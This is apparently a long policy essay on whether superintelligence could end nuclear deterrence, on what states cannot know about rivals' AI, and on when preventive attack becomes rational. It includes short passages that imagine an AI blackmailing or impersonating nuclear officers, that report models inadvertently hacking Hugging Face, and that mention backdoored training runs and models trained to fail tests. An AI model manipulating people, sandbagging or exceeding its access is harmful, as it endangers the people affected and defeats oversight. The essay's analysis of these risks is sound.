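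Even a successful attack on command and control might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a Soviet system that passes launch authority to lower levels if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack endangering its command system would trigger an automatic nuclear strike. These arrangements make disarmament harder but also raise the risk of an accidental launch.

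### Near-perfect missile defence

The leading state might not have to destroy every weapon if it could shoot down those that survived. A defence against long-range missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect the launch, track hundreds of objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them. AI could predict their paths better, help distinguish warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors.

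Attacking is usually cheaper than defending, because a decoy costs much less than an interceptor. Winter-Levy says that the United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A rival can also use missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons that avoid missile defences altogether, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is developing. Fearon adds that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an opponent's territory in advance, as Ukraine recently did with the drones it used against Russian airfields.

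Pimpale, of the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the main argument on the other side. Pimpale argues that cost has kept perfect defence and ocean-wide surveillance out of reach, and that AI could do most of the engineering and paperwork that makes military equipment expensive. If the price of an interceptor fell from $10 million to $100,000, stopping a $1 million missile would cost less than building one. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

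This is a better argument than imagining a miracle weapon, but the example doesn't quite support it because it assumes the interceptor becomes 100 times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the cost of the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

Pimpale's evidence on costs also suggests a smaller saving at first. At two American rocket companies, research, development and administration are roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that for free, a rocket would cost between a third and a half as much as before. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper components and production. Pimpale expects both, citing satellite instruments that sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

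A much richer leading state might not need defense to be cheaper than offense, because it could outspend its rival. But building thousands of interceptors would take years, and the rival would see many of them going up. Even on Pimpale's schedule, a state that reached superintelligence in 2027 would have to stay ahead for most of a decade before it could rely on such a shield.

### Subverting the people in charge

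An advanced AI might get around an air gap by identifying which officers working behind it are most open to blackmail or persuasion and approaching many of them at once. It could also imitate a commander's voice and face, and the Modern War Institute raises the possibility of perfect fakes of key people in the nuclear chain of command.

Printed codes protect well against impersonation, since an officer who needs the right code will not act on a familiar face alone. Real disloyalty is harder to stop, but states can require two people for important steps and move staff between posts. The attacker also risks exposure with every approach. If it needed 20 officers, and each approach had a 95 per cent chance of going unreported, it would have about a 36 per cent chance of approaching all 20 without being reported. Recruiting spies has traditionally taken months or years, while a government that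 learned of the plot could replace its officers quickly.

Fearon also considers an AI that could quickly brainwash a country's leaders or the people in its nuclear command system. He is "not sure what could be done", but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among even the five biggest problems. This is a fair reply for a capability close to mind control, but it leaves open what would happen if AI were merely much better than any spy agency at finding and exploiting human weaknesses.

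A state could also make itself easier to subvert by putting AI into its warning and command systems. A rival might then feed that AI false data without having to deceive an officer directly.

### A plan that nobody can test

Fearon argues that even a superintelligence could not test a plan for a one-off war, and this applies to all these routes. A disarming attack would take thousands of steps, many depending on one another. If a plan had 2,000 essential steps and each had a 99.99 per cent chance of working, the whole plan would have about an 82 per cent chance of working. The attacker would not know this chance, because it could never rehearse the whole attack against the real target.

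Some of the steps are easier to test than this suggests. A navy can test a detection system on its own submarines, or follow a rival's submarine and see whether it returns to port where the system predicted. The AI's record on other difficult problems might also persuade leaders to trust it. But none of this would show what happens when the attacker strikes every target at once and the survivors know they are under attack.

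Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further, arguing, according to Fearon, that finding all of a rival's hidden forces may be *computationally intractable*, meaning that the calculation required grows so fast that no possible computer could finish in time. Part of the difficulty is working out which signals from different sensors come from the same object. If three sensors each detect 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match up the signals. Clever methods avoid checking most of these, but the defender can keep making the problem harder by adding decoys.

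Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the view that AI could be a "fog of war machine", producing false signals faster than a rival could sort them out. For example, a drone could imitate the sound of a submarine.

Limits on present methods may not bind a superintelligence. It cannot break a mathematical limit, but it may be able to avoid the problem the limit applies to. For example, if a new kind of sensor detected submarines clearly, there would be far fewer faint signals to match. Even if some cases of a problem are proven to be impossibly hard, a particular navy may not have created one of them.

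*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, the science would have advanced as much as it would have in a century at the old pace. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

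That is only a supposition, but it shows how badly a decades-long building programme could go wrong. It is less relevant to a short lead, because even at that pace, three months is unlikely to be enough to make submarines easy to find across the oceans. If the rival's research has sped up too, it will also be finding better ways to hide them. The danger comes from a lead that lasts for years while the rival's submarines stay the same.

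Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he might not go as far as Geist. His caution seems right, because Geist's claim would rule out disarmament permanently, and the possibility of new sensors makes it hard to be so sure. The point about testing is more robust because it concerns the confidence of the people giving the order. A superintelligence might have a plan that would work and still be unable to prove it to them.

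### Why 95 per cent is not enough

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, though they take the possibility seriously. The summary of their interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), considers a first strike that destroys 95 per cent of a rival's warheads. If the rival had 300, 15 would survive, enough to destroy several of the attacker's biggest cities. The rival would also have much less reason to hold back, since the attack it wanted to deter would already have happened.

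Missile defence would improve these odds, but perhaps not enough. If it had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of the 15 remaining warheads, the chance that none got through would be only about 21 per cent. If the first strike and the defence were each 99 per cent effective, and failed independently, the chance that none of the original 300 got through would be 97 per cent. Because the two together could achieve what neither could alone, a rival would worry about a missile shield even if it looked inadequate by itself.

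Winter-Levy contrasts the usual academic view, that a few surviving warheads make a first strike pointless, with *damage limitation*, the long-standing American policy of aiming to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They also think being able to limit the damage would make American threats more believable. A state could gain some bargaining power this way without being able to disarm its rival completely.

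The attacker's leaders would still have to give the order. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to trust that claim enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken a leader's moral objections. But the attacker's own cities would still be exposed to retaliation if the strike failed. And if the United States or China did disarm the other, it would still face a frightened, nuclear-armed Russia.

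Much depends on whether AI produces new military capabilities faster than the rival can respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion, because the rival's weapons could be exposed before it had time to adapt. Armed forces would still need time to test the new capabilities and learn to use them, so a cautious government probably would not order a disarming attack in the first few months of a lead. A lead lasting into the 2030s would be much more dangerous. The rival would have to start protecting its forces long before then, without knowing how close the leading state was to being able to disarm it, and fear of losing those forces could tempt it to use them early.

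## What each state cannot know about the other's AI

A state whose nuclear forces may become vulnerable has to decide when to start protecting them, and the decision depends on things its rival keeps secret. There are five main unknowns:

1. whether the rival has superintelligence
2. what the rival's AI can do in war
3. what the rival intends to do with it
4. whether the rival controls it
5. whether the rival has already broken into one's own systems

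A government can know one of these without knowing the rest. Beijing might steal a test report showing that an American model outperforms every human scientist, but not know whether the model can find submarines or whether the President wants to use it for that.

### How each unknown affects a government's choices

Uncertainty about whether a rival has superintelligence can favour either caution or action, depending on when a state thinks its rival got it or will get it. If Chinese leaders think the United States may already have superintelligence, attacking looks reckless, because the Americans could be far stronger than they appear. If they think American superintelligence is a few months away, they have a reason to act while they still can. Delaney expects China to notice an intelligence explosion that takes months or years, but thinks a sudden algorithmic breakthrough could take it by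 surprise.

Military ability is harder to judge, because even the AI's owner may not know what it can do in a war. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states could go to war with each believing it has a good chance of winning. Suppose the United States secretly knows how to blind Chinese radar, and China secretly knows how to jam American drones. Each expects to win, but one might back down if it knew both facts. But fear of weapons the rival has not shown makes both sides more careful.

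Neither state can be sure of the other's intentions. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the *security dilemma*, which arises when steps that a state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe. If an American laboratory moves its researchers behind military-grade security, it may be guarding against theft or hiding a bid for dominance, and a rival would see the same security measures either way. Kreps adds that companies do most of the leading work, and their aims can differ from their government's. A rival could therefore mistake a commercial decision for national policy. A government can wait if it expects restraint from its rival, but it will want to act if it assumes the worst.

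The fourth unknown is whether the rival controls its AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. If the models had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have had to work out whether Washington had ordered it. The possibility of an accident is a good reason to telephone before retaliating, but it is also a reason to want the project stopped because, as Delaney points out, a takeover by an American AI would be no better for China than American dominance.

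Finally, a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its own systems are compromised. The US and Chinese governments already accuse each other of preparing for this. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of attacking China's national time service and planting the means for later destructive cyberattacks. The ministry was responding to US claims that Chinese state hackers had targeted US critical infrastructure. A commander who doubts the warning system may hold fire because the alarm could be false, or may want to launch early while the missiles can still be controlled.

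Delaney suggests that China could insert malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might then be unable to trust its own models for military work. Even if American engineers searched for months and found nothing, they wouldn't know whether the code was well hidden or had never existed.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs largely settled the question in 1961, when American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers.

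No photograph could settle a dispute about AI in the same way. Kreps notes that nuclear weapons were visible and countable, whereas a state can copy computer code, conceal it or disclose only part of it. A state's missile arsenal barely changes in a week, but a state could go from running 1,000 copies of a superintelligent model on Monday to 100,000 on Friday by taking chips away from other work.

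A state can't reliably judge a rival's AI by its test scores, because developers can train towards public tests and scores also depend on how much computing power the model uses. Pruet and colleagues point out that a model may fail many tasks when it reasons briefly but succeed when it has enough computing power to think them through. An outsider who spends $10 on each question therefore learns little about what a government could do with $10,000 a question.

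Outsiders may also be testing a weaker version. In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cyber abilities (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*). Companies use their best models internally before release, and some models may never be released. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, according to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026).

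When an expected American model fails to appear, Chinese analysts have to consider at least three explanations. The model may have disappointed, the company may be keeping it for its own research, or Washington may have blocked it because it was too dangerous. The first would suggest that the American lead is shrinking, while the other two would suggest that it is larger than it looks.

### What outsiders can observe

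Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the Kreps and colleagues collection, is more hopeful about hardware. Advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, and the data centres that house them require visible construction and a lot of electricity. States can therefore estimate roughly how much computing power a rival has. Brundage notes that such an estimate leaves out who really controls the chips, what they are used for and how good the algorithms are.

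| Indicator | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A rough limit on computing power, from sales and customs records | Smuggled chips, and computers rented in other countries |
| Power use | How hard a data centre is working | Whether it is serving customers or improving its own AI |
| Construction | The size of a new site, often months before it opens | Better software in old buildings; sites underground |
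| Staff | Where experts are gathering and what they have stopped publishing | Research done by AI; experts who keep up a normal public life |
| Released models | A minimum level of ability | Stronger unreleased models; how much of the ability came from copying |

A data centre might use 80 per cent of its computing power to answer customers' questions in March and 80 per cent to automate AI research in April. Its electricity bill could be the same in both months, even though the second use is much more alarming. Differences in algorithms are also hard to see from outside. If two laboratories each use 100 megawatts, but one has a method that gets four times as much work from each chip, they will look equal in satellite images.

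Staff can reveal a secret project by no longer publishing or speaking publicly. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb. China's AI companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so a sudden stop would attract attention in Washington. But a company might also stop because it wanted to charge for access. And when AI does most of the research, a project can grow without recruiting anyone.

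Released models are ambiguous evidence of a state's AI capability because a good score can come from copying. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and China's foreign ministry called the accusations smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The dispute matters for judging whether China could take the lead, because distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking.

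Pruet and colleagues propose two measures of hardware that would be more informative than a count of chips. *National inference compute* is the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality. *Compute mobilization latency* is the time from a government's decision to take over computing power until it can use that power. Suppose one country has 900 units of computing power but can free only 50 in the first month of a crisis, while its rival has 100 and can free them all. The rival has twice as much usable computing power during that month. Neither measure would reveal a new algorithm.

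### What a 30 per cent estimate could justify

An indicator can be fairly accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose American analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that China is months from superintelligence, and then see a large Chinese company move most of its computing power from customers to secret research. They believe they would see this in 80 per cent of cases where China was that close and 10 per cent of cases where it was not. By those estimates, the chance that China is months away is still only about 30 per cent.

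*Bayes' theorem*, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new estimate. In 1,000 situations like this one, China is close in 50, and the indicator raises an alarm in 40 of those. It also raises a false alarm in 95 of the other 950. Of the 135 alarms, 40 are real, so the chance that China is close is now about 30 per cent. If there had been no alarm, the chance would have dropped to about 1 per cent.

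The answer depends heavily on the analysts' initial estimate. With the same evidence, a sceptic who began at 1 per cent would reach 7 per cent, and an alarmed colleague who began at 20 per cent would reach 67 per cent. A second indicator of the same quality would raise an estimate of 30 per cent to 77 per cent, but only if its errors were unrelated to the first one's. A surge in electricity use at the same company would not meet that condition, because the same harmless project could explain both signs.

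At a probability of 30 per cent, a government could justify precautions that are cheap and easy to undo, such as gathering more intelligence, replacing weak encryption, keeping more missile submarines at sea and asking Beijing directly what was going on. As a rough rule, a precaution that would fully prevent a loss is worth taking at these odds if the loss would be more than about 3.4 times as bad as the precaution's downsides. Those downsides include the rival's reaction as well as the expense, since extra submarines at sea might alarm Beijing as much as the original evidence alarmed Washington.

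An attack would be much harder to justify. There would be a 70 per cent chance that the country attacked was not months from superintelligence, and the estimate does not cover the other unknowns. If there were also a 40 per cent chance that the Chinese AI would give Beijing decisive power, and a 50 per cent chance that Beijing would then use it to subjugate the United States, the chance of the outcome Washington feared would be about 6 per cent.

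Leaders may not reason this way under pressure. In the same Kreps and colleagues collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A president who hears that the indicator catches 80 per cent of real cases could easily conclude that there is an 80 per cent chance China is close.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

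A real case of this uncertainty began publicly on 2 December 2026, when the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies said the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

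Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and worked with it on what to disclose and when. They said the post-quantum standards were not affected and there was no immediate threat to the public. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they used and the exact dates of the discoveries. Both companies brought forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

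America's allies learned more than its rivals did. Britain's cybersecurity agency heard about the encryption threat from its American partner through classified channels and confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. A British official would not identify the algorithms. A Russian security website complained that the agencies had confirmed the discovery without saying which ciphers were at risk (Antipov, 2026, *Все обсуждали Anthropic, а спецслужбы молчали о другом*).

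Other governments therefore had to guess. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families of encryption that protect most websites, was affected. Constantin reports that the laboratories had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power. This leaves Beijing wondering whether the NSA already has that computing power and is using it.

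The NSA warned that America's adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read once they had the means, and American agencies could do the same to them. If the United States recorded a Chinese diplomatic message in 2024 and learns to decrypt it in 2027, new encryption adopted that year will not protect it. Beijing would have to consider which of its old secrets the United States might already know, such as negotiating positions or the names of informants.

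Outsiders can easily overestimate a threat like this. After the NSA's warnings about encryption, the price of bitcoin fell, and Elon Musk declared that older protocols were no longer secure. Segal, in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, objects that the warnings did not say this. He thinks rapid breakthroughs in AI have conditioned people to believe that no institution or technology is safe. Foreign intelligence services have even more reason than bitcoin traders to assume the worst.

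The United States also gave its rivals some evidence of defensive intent by warning everyone to replace the vulnerable encryption. A government that wanted to exploit the weaknesses for as long as possible would have said nothing. The evidence is not conclusive, because the United States might have collected what it wanted first, or might have issued the warning because it expected others to find the same flaws.

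Mathematical secrets are hard to keep because others may well discover them independently. Pruet and colleagues cite British intelligence, which invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years until outside researchers published the idea. Chinese models are already doing related work. In the first two months of public testing, researchers credited them with helping to find 63 weaknesses in proposed Chinese encryption standards, 25 of them critical, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). Those standards were experimental, so the result does not show that China can break the encryption in wide use.

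In July, Anthropic published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. In December the flaws were in working systems, and the company kept its methods secret. If this pattern continues, rivals will be able to learn the least about the discoveries that matter most for security.

### Ambiguity against speed

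Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a long period of uncertainty or a fast race is more dangerous. Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals have or how they will react. From 1945 to 1962, similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that a faster and more visible advance would shorten the dangerous period. AGI might then help prevent wars, for example by simulating how each side would interpret a blockade.

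Brundage thinks speed is the danger. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks competition at that pace makes companies and states cut corners on safety and makes a "flash war" more likely, in which automated systems escalate before people understand what is happening. The Cold War rivals had years to develop theories of deterrence and set up hotlines, but AI could change the balance within weeks.

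The total risk of a race depends on the risk each year as well as on its length. A slow race with a 2 per cent chance of a major crisis each year for 15 years would have a total risk of about 26 per cent, and a fast race with a 15 per cent chance each year for two years would have a total risk of about 28 per cent. Kreps's argument requires the yearly risk to stay fairly low when the pace increases, but Brundage expects it to rise sharply.

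Kreps's argument is harder to apply when one state has a large lead. She assumes governments can observe a rival's test results and the scale of its training, but a state far ahead may have the most to gain from hiding both. She acknowledges that an open state could lose out to a secretive one. She also expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which would leave much more time to build habits of openness than a 2027 scenario does.

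The arrival of superintelligence would not end the uncertainty either. China might learn for certain that the United States had it and still not know what it could do in war, what Washington wanted or whether anyone controlled it. Chinese leaders would also be unlikely to trust the shared simulations that Kreps hopes for, because the forecasts would come from the American superintelligence they were worried about.

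Faster research makes ambiguity worse because intelligence takes time to collect and check. Suppose China's spies need three months to produce a reliable report on an American laboratory. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the laboratory will have made what used to be 30 months of progress by the time the report reaches Beijing. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to attack if it believes it will have time to respond to a rival's new capability. China would have little reason to believe this if its reports were that far behind.

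A very fast advance could also be over before the trailing state had time to organise an attack. This might prevent a war, but a trailing state that expected such an advance would have a reason to act before the race accelerated. Brundage's account therefore seems closer to the truth if one state has a large lead around 2027. His own timetable was too early, though, as he expected AI to be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. Kreps is right that miscalculation comes from uncertainty, but a fast and secret race would probably increase that uncertainty.

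### Deception

Better AI could help a state learn about a rival's AI project, since it can search more satellite pictures and intercepted messages than any human team. It could also help the rival hide the project, as RAND's Edward Geist argues about nuclear forces. The rival could forge thousands of internal emails, advertise jobs at a laboratory that does not exist, or train its public model to do badly on certain tests.

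Deception can work without convincing anybody of a particular lie. In the earlier example, an alarm raised the estimated chance that China was close from 5 per cent to 30. If China spread enough false signs to raise the false-alarm rate from 10 to 40 per cent, the same alarm would raise the estimate to only about 10 per cent. China could also hide the real signs, so that the indicator caught 20 per cent of real cases instead of 80. An alarm would again raise the estimate to only about 10 per cent, and seeing nothing would be much less reassuring, leaving the estimate at 4 or 5 per cent instead of 1.

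Geist's argument is more persuasive for documents and messages than for buildings. A fake email takes almost no effort to produce, but a convincing fake data centre needs deliveries, staff and a large supply of electricity, and an analyst's AI may notice if one of these doesn't match the others. It is also easier to make a small site look suspicious than to hide a huge one.

A large lead would probably deepen the trailing state's uncertainty. Pruet and colleagues describe traps that look attractive unless an opponent thinks many moves ahead. A state whose AI plans further ahead can set traps that its rival cannot recognise, and can see through the rival's traps. The trailing state might therefore understand almost nothing about a rival that understands it fairly well.

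### Whether the leading state should reveal its lead

Secrecy protects the leader's methods from copying and lets the leader exploit the rival's hidden weaknesses before the rival repairs them. It may also prevent an attack while the project is still vulnerable. But a secret capability deters nobody, and a rival that discovers it will probably suspect the worst. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent a month, a secret has a 73 per cent chance of lasting three months but a 28 per cent chance of lasting a year. A state that expects to finish quickly therefore has more reason to choose secrecy.

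Revealing the lead could strengthen the leader's negotiating position and correct exaggerated fears. It could also show the rival which research is worth copying, or persuade it that time is running out. Pruet and colleagues say it is difficult to decide when to reveal clandestine capabilities. They warn that better information can also encourage aggression, for example if a rival learns about a gap in the leader's defences.

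A state can reveal an ability without revealing how it works, as the American companies did in December. It could also prove the ability by solving a problem its rival chose, such as breaking a cipher made for the test. This would show that the leader could do at least that much, but not what else it could do. A frightened rival mostly wants to know the limits of the leader's AI, and neither a demonstration nor a public promise can establish them without agreed inspections.

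The leading state would probably do best to announce dangerous capabilities early, while its lead is still too small to give anyone a reason to attack. It could keep the methods secret and give the rival time to repair its defences. An American government would struggle to stay silent for long anyway, because thousands of employees, investors and foreign partners know something about the country's leading companies. China might keep a project secret for longer, but if Washington discovered it late, American leaders would have to assess a large Chinese lead with very little time and almost no reliable information.

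## When a state would attack to stop a rival's AI

Two governments that agree on how a war between them would end should be able to avoid it. Each could take roughly what it would have won, and both would save lives and money. One reason governments sometimes fight anyway, according to James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is the *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep it. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power explain several seemingly unrelated kinds of war.

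Superintelligence could cause such a shift. The United States might promise to leave China's government and territory alone once it had superintelligence, and China might accept if it could rely on that promise. But if the United States became strong enough to dominate China, it could also break the promise. China might therefore prefer to fight while it still had a reasonable chance of winning.

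### The condition for attacking

In a simple version of the argument, everything in dispute between the two states is worth 1. The declining state's choice depends on four numbers:

- p₁ is its prospects in a war now
- p₂ is its prospects in a war later, when its rival is stronger
- c is the cost of war, on the same scale
- d is the weight it gives to the future, which leaves 1 − d for the present

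A war now settles the dispute for good and is worth p₁ − c. If the state keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer today is everything in dispute, but today counts for only 1 − d. Later, the rival will offer just enough to make war not worth fighting. That is p₂ − c, or nothing if a later war would cost the declining state more than it could expect to win. The declining state therefore attacks if

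p₁ − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, p₂ − c)

The left side is the value of war now, and the right side is the highest possible value of peace. Suppose China is the declining state, with p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.05 and d = 0.9.

| Cost of war | War now is worth | Peace is worth at most | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Attack |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Hold back |

China attacks if the cost of doing so is below 0.5 and holds back if it is above. At a cost of 0.2, China would also hold back if it could count on keeping slightly more than a third of what is in dispute, since exactly a third would give it 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, the same as attacking. The United States would also do better under that deal than in a war. China attacks anyway because it doesn't believe the United States would honour the deal once it no longer had to.

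Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war. Suppose losing everything in dispute has a cost of 1, a conventional war costs 0.05, and a nuclear war would cost 5. A 3 per cent risk of nuclear war then brings the total expected cost to 0.2, and a 10 per cent risk brings it to 0.55. In this example China should attack if the risk is 3 per cent but not if it is 10 per cent, and no government can estimate the risk that precisely. The cost also depends on what leaders think they are about to lose. If they expected their state to disappear, they might rate nuclear war as only twice as bad as defeat. The 10 per cent risk would then give a total cost of 0.25, and China would attack.

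A secure second strike also gives a state less to fear from a rival's superintelligence. If China's nuclear forces could still protect its core interests after the United States had superintelligence, China might expect to keep half of what was in dispute. Peace would then be worth up to 0.55 to China, more than a war with losses of 0.2. A nuclear-armed state therefore has the strongest motive to attack when it expects to lose its deterrent, and that expectation could start a war even if it were wrong.

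The calculation so far leaves out the possibility that China wins a war without ending the threat. An attack might miss the important computers, or the rival might have copies of its model elsewhere. Suppose an attack has a cost of 0.2 and only a 40 per cent chance of stopping the project, and that failure leaves China with its later prospects of 0.05. War is then worth 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.07, and China holds back. Attacking makes sense only if the chance of success is at least about 45 per cent. Even a successful attack may only delay the project, in which case China would face the same choice again with a much more hostile rival.

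### Why estimates of the risk differ

Two RAND researchers applied this kind of reasoning to AI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, built a framework around four variables, which the newsletter Import AI quotes:

1. the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
2. how effective different preventive strategies would be
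3. what those strategies would cost
4. how inevitable conflict with the rival seems

The first three correspond roughly to the gap between p₁ and p₂, the chance that an attack works, and c. The simple model leaves out the fourth by assuming that the stronger state will always take as much as it can. A government that thinks its rival may never take that much has less reason to fight.

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. After working through three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of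 Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are much more worried about an attack. The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, they argue, America's rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. Americans who find a Chinese superintelligence intolerable should expect Chinese leaders to feel the same way about an American one.

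They see three ways in which a race could avoid a serious risk of war:

- Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and the United States would not need to hurry.
- The United States might hide its progress, which they think unlikely for such a large project.
- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning the race, but that requires a close contest with no time to spare for safety.

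Better security at American laboratories would make it harder for China to steal research, but it would also make force more attractive, because China has less need to attack if it can keep up through theft. Concentrating the work at a few guarded sites would also make the project easier to destroy in a single attack.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because *The Manhattan Trap* considers what would happen if leaders accepted the premises for racing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack is 30 per cent if leaders firmly believe a decisive advantage is coming and 1 per cent if they don't. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they believe it, the overall chance of an attack is about 4 per cent. If there is a 50 per cent chance, the overall chance is about 15 per cent. An estimate made in 2025 could therefore become outdated as governments take superintelligence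 more seriously.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI could become helps leaders prepare, but it also gives them a reason to attack. If advisers keep quiet, leaders may learn of an intelligence explosion only when it is under way and have to decide in a hurry.

Timing is a weak point in Katzke and Futerman's argument. They think superintelligence is likely to bring a decisive advantage only if military capability improves extremely fast, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. But a very fast improvement also gives rivals little time to notice and prepare an attack. To attack in time, they might have to act on early warning signs, when they were still more likely than not to be wrong.

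The paper cites a war game in which states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This supports the paper's view of the incentives, but players don't risk their own cities, so the game is weak evidence of how often real governments would attack.

Katzke and Futerman think a race is avoidable. They describe the situation as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but wants to race if it expects the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 9, a mutual race 1, and holding back while the other races 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would want to race whatever the other did. Which game the states are in depends on whether they prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. Leaders might prefer winning alone if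 they were sure they could control superintelligence and would not be attacked while developing it.

### What states have done before

Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in 1981 met most of the conditions for a preventive attack. Israel feared that an Iraqi bomb would threaten its survival. The target was a single large, visible site, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran. The raid destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. Historians still disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq's progress towards a bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one.

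The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided not to. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power. President Johnson's advisers rejected an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected that bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium, so a strike based on their understanding might have missed the most important facilities.

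A case from 1969 is closer to an AI race between nuclear powers. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union was far stronger, and China had only a small nuclear arsenal, but the Soviets never attacked.

| Target | Could it retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Decision |
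|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | No | Israel attacked |
| China, 1963–64 | No, but it was formally allied with the Soviet Union | The United States held back |
| China, 1969 | Yes, on a small scale | The Soviet Union held back |
| Iran, June 2025 | No | Israel and the United States attacked |

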